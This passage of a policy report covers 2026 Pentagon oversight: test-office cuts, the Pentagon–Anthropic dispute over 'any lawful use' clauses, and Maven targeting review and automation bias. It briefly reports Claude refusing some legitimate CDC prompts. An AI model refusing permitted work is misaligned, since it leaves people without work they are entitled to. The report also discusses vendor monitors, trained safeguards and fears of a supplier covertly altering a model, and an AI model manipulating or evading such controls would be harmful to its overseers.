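The loss of senior posts may matter as much as the overall cut in staff. The office's deputy directors used to rank roughly level with two-star generals. Mid-ranking civilians took over their work in addition to their own, and one of them may now have to tell a general that a programme he supports doesn't work. The director told GAO he was trying to turn these roles into senior supervisory posts, although at a lower rank than before.

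### The annual reports disappear from public view

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. An earlier version of DOT&E's *Publications* page listed every report back to 2000. It also included a list of programmes under oversight, which the office had cleared for public release in May. Later, only holders of a Pentagon access card could open DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026).

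The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a weak reason to hide old reports, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy, but it is a reasonable worry about future ones. On 17 August, anyone who knew the old web addresses could still open many of the files, and POGO posted copies and links, so the removal inconvenienced American readers more than foreign spies. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site.

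In POGO's view, the removal also appears to break the law. One statute requires the office to give Congress a version of its annual report that is unclassified and needs no special protection. Another requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Congress has already partly dealt with the security problem by letting the office put sensitive findings in a separate classified report.

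Before Hegseth took over the Pentagon, officials under President Biden also wanted less disclosure. They planned to put a restrictive label on the reports but gave up after public criticism. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, thinks the reports had already become much less informative than they were under Presidents Bush and Obama. The reports still contained figures that are hard to find elsewhere, including all the pass rates in the table above.

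### What Congress has asked for

Some of the concern in Congress is bipartisan. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said soon after the order that he had questions about a change that would be "a reversal of congressional policy". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 then required the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to carry out its duties, and to provide resources for outside research support. Appropriators separately gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not reported by May 2026, well after the deadline.

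GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised several questions for lawmakers, including whether to require the office to oversee middle-tier projects. Such a rule would close the largest gap the auditors found, but without more staff, it could leave the remaining reviewers with even more work each.

In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) on 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. Their letter included 26 questions. They asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate, whether the military services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes left the list, and what part the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had played. Quade had acknowledged in an earlier reply to Warren that the cost-cutting body took part in the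 internal review.

They asked for answers by 26 August. Defense News reported no reply five days after that date, and none appears to have become public by early December. Hegseth may be able to remove much of the worry about the shorter list, for example by showing that most of the 92 programmes had finished their tests. His fiscal 2027 request, the first since Congress told him to ask for enough money, would cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

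## Who decides how a purchased AI model may be used?

A company that sells an AI model to the military may forbid commanders to use it for particular jobs, even if testers have found that it does them well. Large AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their products, and in 2026 Hegseth set out to stop such policies from binding the military. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to give up its last two restrictions. A week after praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities", Hegseth excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk.

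### How "any lawful use" became a condition of sale

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth made this a rule for every supplier in the January 2026 AI strategy. The strategy, a Department of War memorandum, gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services, whether for a chatbot that drafts leave forms or a tool that proposes targets.

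In February, Inside Government Contracts noted that the Pentagon had not published the language. No standard text appears to have become public since, so it is unclear what wording the Pentagon adopted or whether it met the July deadline. It did issue AI contract templates on 20 October, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as covering truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

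The closest published equivalent is a civilian clause for large language models, introduced on 19 October by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies. Where it applies, the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. An earlier draft went further and would have let agencies use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA retreated from that in June, as Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

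An "any lawful use" clause removes the seller's own limits on use but leaves in place those set by statutes, the Constitution, the law of war and the Pentagon's rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its own rules, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Without the contract text, outsiders can't tell whether a use that broke a directive but no statute would count as lawful.

### Policies, contract terms and technical safeguards

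| Limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy (the seller's list of forbidden uses) | The seller, unless a contract fixes its content | The seller, if it runs the service and keeps logs; otherwise only the customer |
| Contract term | Both sides, by agreement | Whoever can inspect the use, which on a classified network means the government and its contractors |
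| Safeguard trained into the model | The seller, by training a new version | Users notice a refusal, but may not notice a subtly worse answer |
| Filter or monitor around the model | Whoever runs the system | Whoever can read its records |

Anthropic's limits on military use were weak. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy when the Pentagon used the model through them, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gave the prompts risk scores, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

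Safeguards trained into a model apply whatever the contract says. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A supplier could accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests, so the Pentagon would have to test for refusals as well as sign the clause.

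### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had few complaints about Anthropic before the talks. It granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's military usage policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During the talks, Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael from December 2025.

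On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, since declaring Anthropic a risk implied that Claude was dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the military needed it.

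Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

He made the formal determination on 3 March. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

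### The government's case

Hegseth argues mainly from democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected an AI company's managers. If sellers could add their own rules, the limits on military force would vary by supplier, and a company that disapproved of a war could change its policy while the war was being fought. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate "without human involvement". By this account, the Pentagon objected to letting a company decide and was not asking to do what the company feared.

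Michael also argued that a ship's crew with 60 seconds to stop a drone swarm can't wait for a company to answer the phone. He told the California court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny.

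The government's best technical argument is that a company that can't change a model already on a military network still trains the next one, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing that AI would be "totally different" in three months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Pentagon tests would catch a model that refused every question about missiles, but they could miss rarer faults. A model that mishandled one request in 1,000 would have a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without an error.

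Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier of critical AI takes the work but reserves control over lawful military uses.

### Anthropic's case

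Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company restricted Claude's use in weapons because it knew how Claude failed and did not think it could select and attack targets reliably enough when a mistake might kill the wrong people. Manufacturers of dangerous equipment routinely set similar limits.

The offer of exceptions weakens this argument if Michael described it accurately, since a telephone call would not make the model more reliable. But Michael's account was the main evidence for the offer, and the court found no sign that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

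The surveillance restriction rests more on a gap in the law. Amodei argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind. For example, an analyst at an agency that may lawfully read public posts and buy commercial location data might compile 20 profiles a week by hand. That labour has always limited how many people the agency could watch, but a model could compile profiles of millions, with each step still lawful. The government can answer that Congress should fill such gaps. That is right in principle, but until Congress acts, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the gap open.

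Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it remotely. Each new version has to pass security tests and evaluations by cloud providers and the Pentagon before anyone uses it in operations. This evidence rules out Anthropic switching Claude off in the middle of a battle, but it does not resolve the worry about the next version.

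Anthropic also said the Pentagon had a simpler remedy. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, told the appeals judges that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms, but they disagreed about whether it could also label the company a threat and make other companies stop using its products.

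### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that define the term differently, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The 2010 statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

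On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the 2010 law. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Government lawyers had since backed away from the memorandum's claim that Anthropic kept secret access to installed models, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the memorandum tied largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misread the statute. She also found no legal basis for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

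Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. A week later, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because Lin's ruling did not cover the second designation, which only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review.

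In April that court had declined to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic probably acted "with noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They reasoned that a company that shapes its model's behaviour through training can manipulate it within the meaning of the law, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". They also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's possible uses of Claude.

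Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she thought the term required deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions that a company enforces openly. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI, Google and xAI could all present the same kind of risk, because they also shape their models through training, and the secretary would have wide discretion over which of them to exclude. Henderson's reading has the practical advantage of limiting that discretion. The majority would reply that a supplier with declared objections to certain uses is more likely to train its models against them. That suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic planned to do so.

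The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years, but Hegseth acted only after the refusal. Lin answered that the same restrictions had applied for two years without causing concern, and that Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government also told her that it feared secret alterations whatever the contract's terms. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the risk, and it is harder to explain the exclusion by the refusal alone.

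The four judges who have ruled on the merits are therefore evenly divided, though they applied different laws. Anthropic had broad outside support, and the Clearinghouse's docket lists briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that companies may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

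On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to intervene, but not how often it declines to. No decision appears to have become public by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stands.

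### What rival suppliers accepted

At the start of May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for "any lawful use" of their technology on classified networks. Claw Times, an AI news site relaying a Guardian report, names them as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection AI. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* counts eight companies and describes the permission as covering lawful operational purposes.

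The full contracts do not appear to be public, so these labels could hide differences. One company might have promised to remove trained refusals on request, while another might have agreed only not to sue over a forbidden use. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's exclusion, and outsiders would need to see the contract and the technical design to judge whether he was right.

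### Moving classified work to other models

Trump gave the Pentagon six months, until late August, to stop using Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon later worked to a deadline of 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

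On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month. No public confirmation seems to have followed, and the Pentagon has not published the cost of the switch. Contractors bear part of that cost because they have to find the model in their software, replace it and check that everything still works.

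Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products from more of their work than the law requires. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found that some contracting offices only wanted companies to confirm whether they used the products, while others demanded a detailed written statement or removal by a set date. After the appeals ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published by Law360, suggested that contractors consider giving up the products entirely. For a firm with one defence contract and 50 civilian ones, that may be cheaper than proving that Claude is never used in its defence work.

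Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no test results and had led the dispute, so his remarks are not a fair comparison of the models. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is not a fair comparison either, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect it to their email.

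Michael also said that relying on one model was a mistake by the Pentagon, regardless of the dispute. With two or three models already approved for classified work, it could have switched suppliers in February without needing six months, and it would have had less reason to threaten anyone.

### Did the Pentagon change suppliers' limits or choose among suppliers?

The agreements with the other companies do not prove that pressure works. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, those companies had no such limits to give up, and the Pentagon selected willing suppliers without changing anyone's policy. To show a change, researchers would need to compare the terms each company offered the military before February and after May, and no such comparison appears to be public.

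Anthropic's behaviour suggests that bargaining won more concessions than punishment did. The company gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, when it stood to gain a larger role on GenAI.mil. It has kept the last two since the designation, despite estimating that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that estimate for a court and had reason to put it high, but even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A smaller supplier might well give in to a threat of that size before any dispute became public, and outsiders would be unable to count such cases.

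The government has also been inconsistent about how much the restrictions matter. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which is useful for defending computer networks, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Trump told CNBC that the company was "shaping up" and could "be of great use", according to GovWin. Officials insisted on their clause when they could replace Claude with ChatGPT, but were more flexible about a product they could not easily get elsewhere.

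## Do people still control and answer for the systems that are funded?

An officer using a military AI tool needs enough time and information to reject a bad suggestion, whatever the contract permits. If she accepts one, someone else must be able to find out why. Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best case for checking whether these two conditions are met, because the Pentagon has funded it generously and relied on it in the war with Iran.

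### From sensor data to a proposed target

A Maven user works on a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares it to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots cover the map, each with details such as its coordinates, its elevation and whether it is friend or foe. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes roughly this sequence:

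1. Maven draws together satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data.
2. Computer vision models pick out objects in the images, while language models scan and summarise documents. Anthropic's Claude was one of these language models when the war began.
3. The software suggests possible targets and helps staff compare ways to hit them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.
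4. A planner assembles the strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.
5. People review the target and decide whether to attack it.

Fixed targets get more review than moving or newly found ones. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps lists of fixed sites that analysts have built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at a site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. A missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel gets none of those years of preparation. AI helps most with moving or newly found targets like this one, but these are also the targets for which people have the least time to check the software's advice.

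A heavy workload can also weaken review, even if no one abolishes it. Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, a modest figure invented for illustration, the Pentagon would need more than 330 reviewers working at once to keep up. The actual pace of strikes was much slower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Fourteen reviewers working around the clock could have given each of those targets 20 minutes, so the number of strikes doesn't prove that anyone rushed the reviews. But if Maven sent the same 14 people 200 proposals in one hour, they would have about four minutes for each.

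Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time military operators have for review is "exceedingly small". Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### From a pilot project to a $1.5 billion request

The sums attached to Maven have grown quickly, but none of those in the table is money the Pentagon is known to have spent.

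| Date | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling on a five-year contract that first covered five commands |
| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Raised ceiling on the same contract, through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2027 | Over $1.5 billion | Request to Congress, to give more military users access |

*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives the contract figures. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders on one network. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) gives the request. If the whole request is for a single year, it exceeds the ceiling on the entire multi-year contract.

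By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing" and turn a promising initiative into a lasting capability. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met it.

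The order could improve human control. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that the military services had not set up formal training because Maven was not a programme of record. Some troops took classes, but the Pentagon used the software in war without standard training for users in how to judge its recommendations. The services are expected to provide training and maintenance for a system with a permanent budget.

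Probasco also thinks Maven became popular because it had so little structure, and she worries that its new status could stop it improving. That risk is real, but it is a poor reason to leave targeting staff without training. A former senior defence official said that, as a programme of record, Maven could change from a display of intelligence into a platform from which commanders direct attacks. If the Pentagon made it its main command platform, the official said, Palantir could be locked in "for a decade". Officials who later found that Maven's reviewers were missing errors would then have much less freedom to buy something else.

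### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, either by following a wrong suggestion or by overlooking something because the machine did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

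In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a decision closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants usually changed their answers when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the advice to about 50 percent afterwards, no better than chance.

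In a study also from 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If military users follow the same pattern, a short introductory class could make them worse reviewers than they were before.

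None of these experiments tested trained targeting staff using Maven. They can consult colleagues and lawyers, and they have more time than a participant who glimpses a picture. Over months of use, they may also learn which of the software's suggestions to doubt. But they work long shifts under pressure to keep up with the enemy, so the experiments could understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

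The bias does the most damage when the software is less accurate than the people it advises. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. On those figures, an analyst who accepted every identification would be considerably less accurate than one working without the software. Newer models may have closed the gap, and the figures cover only identifying objects, not deciding whether to attack them.

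The Pentagon could measure the bias in an exercise. Suppose testers slip 50 known schools and clinics into a list of 1,000 proposed targets. Human review is working fairly well if reviewers reject 48 of them, but if they reject only 30, then 40 percent of these mistakes get past review even though a person has approved every strike. No such result for Maven appears to be public.

### What investigators and reporters have found about the Minab school

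On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published estimates of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. By 5 March, an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then began a formal investigation that would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings.

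Leaked accounts point mainly to old intelligence. The US military had listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports this, citing the Los Angeles Times, and adds that the military's computer systems did not share information with each other. Albergotti's sources say satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that an internet search could have found the school.

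Whether AI contributed is unconfirmed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command declined to comment in March, citing the investigation. O'Connor writes that media reports have blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Albergotti's sources blame people and say AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Both accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and some of those who know Maven best helped build or use it.

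Part of the disagreement may come from treating several different claims as one. Maven is unlikely to have proposed the building as a new target, because the compound had probably been on a target list for years. It could more plausibly have passed on or ranked the outdated entry. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used the software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it handled this one. The pace of planning may also have left reviewers too little time, but only the investigators' records could show this. Kevin Baker's argument that Maven selected the school therefore remains unproven, although the leaks support what he says about outdated information.

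The case for more AI is also stronger here than its critics usually admit. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the new walls. But reviewers normally request that comparison only if they notice something wrong, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. If the Pentagon ran the comparison automatically on every fixed target before a strike, a tired reviewer could find a mistake without first suspecting one.

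There is also little public evidence about Maven and civilian deaths in earlier operations. In 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a set of US air strikes. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the first such statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in Iraq, where up to three civilians had reportedly died. The admission doesn't show that the software misidentified a target, since a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill people nearby.

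### The staff who would check for civilian harm

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Pentagon began hiring people to do this in 2022, but most of them have since gone. They were hired under a plan with 133 actions, which Just Security traces to press reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria.

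| Group | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects data | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 or 10, depending on the source | 1 |

Officials estimated that all civilian-protection work had cost about $80 million, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). That included an estimated $7 million a year for the centre, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The $80 million is around 5 percent of the fiscal 2027 request for Maven. The programme lost almost all of its funding, though the exact amount left does not seem to be public.

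Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the civilian protection work "woke" and at odds with lethality. In early 2025 he asked senior commanders to choose between losing 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, and two rejected all three options because they wanted to keep everything. Central Command's leaders warned that losing the staff would increase "target misidentification", and said the work had made their forces more lethal. Because these officers would run the next war in the region, their warning is strong evidence against the idea that civilian protection hinders fighting.

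The Army's civilian leaders disagreed with the commanders and called the programme redundant. Their argument was reasonable, because commanders already have a legal duty to avoid unlawful harm to civilians, and planners and lawyers already review targets. The programme also had problems before Hegseth arrived. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the programme's steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and tracked their progress badly. Even so, the inspectors judged that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four partly complete. After that, the work stalled and some of the progress was lost.

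As of April 2026, Hegseth had not formally announced a decision on the programme, but officials had stopped funding its database, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and let staff leave or moved them to other jobs. The inspectors concluded that the Pentagon might be failing to follow a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, partly agreed with their recommendations and said reviews were under way, but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance.

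Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept reports that Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. An outside group's count can include errors, and the Pentagon needs investigators to find them. The Minab strike doesn't show that the staff cuts caused deaths, because the outdated entry predated the cuts by years and it is unknown whether a full team would have reviewed that target.

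The remaining staff have turned to AI themselves. They used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilians in an area, and a defence official told The Intercept that it offered better protection. They also built an assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That speed would help an office that has lost three-quarters of its people, but the published figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the abandoned database would have supplied some of the records such a tool needs.

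In April Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size, and commanders supported him. No final decision appears to have become public by early December. Lewis also wants to change what the Pentagon buys. Militaries rarely ask companies for features that prevent civilian harm, he said, "so they don't get them". One inexpensive feature would be an automatic warning that a target's file is seven years old, which the Pentagon could require in Maven's next contract.

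### Who approved, tested and used the software, and who can find out

Accountability involves four separate questions: who approved the purchase, who tested the product, who used it, and who can find out afterwards what happened. The Pentagon has answered some far better than others.

Feinberg's name is on both of the main funding decisions about Palantir in 2026, so it is clear who is responsible for approving them. On 4 August he signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", in which he told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through 31 March 2027. He also told them to look for ways to pay for more through December 2028. He didn't name any products or say which accounts the money would come from, according to Vincent. Officials may spend less than the limit, but if they spent all of it, they would pay Palantir about $1 million a day for nearly eight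 months.

Feinberg justified the memo by writing that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. That help is sensible to buy during a war that has used up so many munitions, and there is no sign that this money was for targeting. An unnamed official told Vincent that such memos are "standard practice" and that the Pentagon issues them for many companies. The official said this one reflected the work of Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that brings business executives into military purchasing, but would not give an example involving another company or identify the services. Without a list of services, neither Congress nor a competitor can judge whether someone else could provide them for less.

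It is less clear who manages Maven now that Feinberg has moved it to the AI office. After the office was renamed in November, Pentagon spokespersons refused to name its director. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Stanley had said the office's programmes would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner" while the change spread through the department's systems. Names could therefore be missing from the office's website because its redesign is unfinished, but the Pentagon hasn't said so.

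Outsiders know least about testing. Feinberg moved responsibility for Maven's authorisation to operate from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to Emil Michael's office, but the authorisation is a security approval and does not show how often Maven's suggestions are right. In spring 2026, journalists were still quoting accuracy figures from 2024. The testing office may have newer results, but it has removed its annual reports from its public website.

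To decide whether a commander is legally responsible in a case like Minab, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, how old the information was and how long the reviewer looked at it. If the screen showed a naval base with no warning, the fault lies mostly with whoever maintained the list. If it showed a warning and the reviewer dismissed it in ten seconds, the reviewer or the commander who set the pace is more at fault. The public doesn't know which of these happened, or who approved the strike.

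Finding out what happened in an attack depends on people outside the chain of command that carried it out. The Pentagon took a good precaution by giving the Minab investigation to a general from outside Central Command. According to lawmakers cited in a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, the general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Careful investigations take months, and officials may need to protect secret targeting methods, but a public summary would not have to reveal how Maven works.

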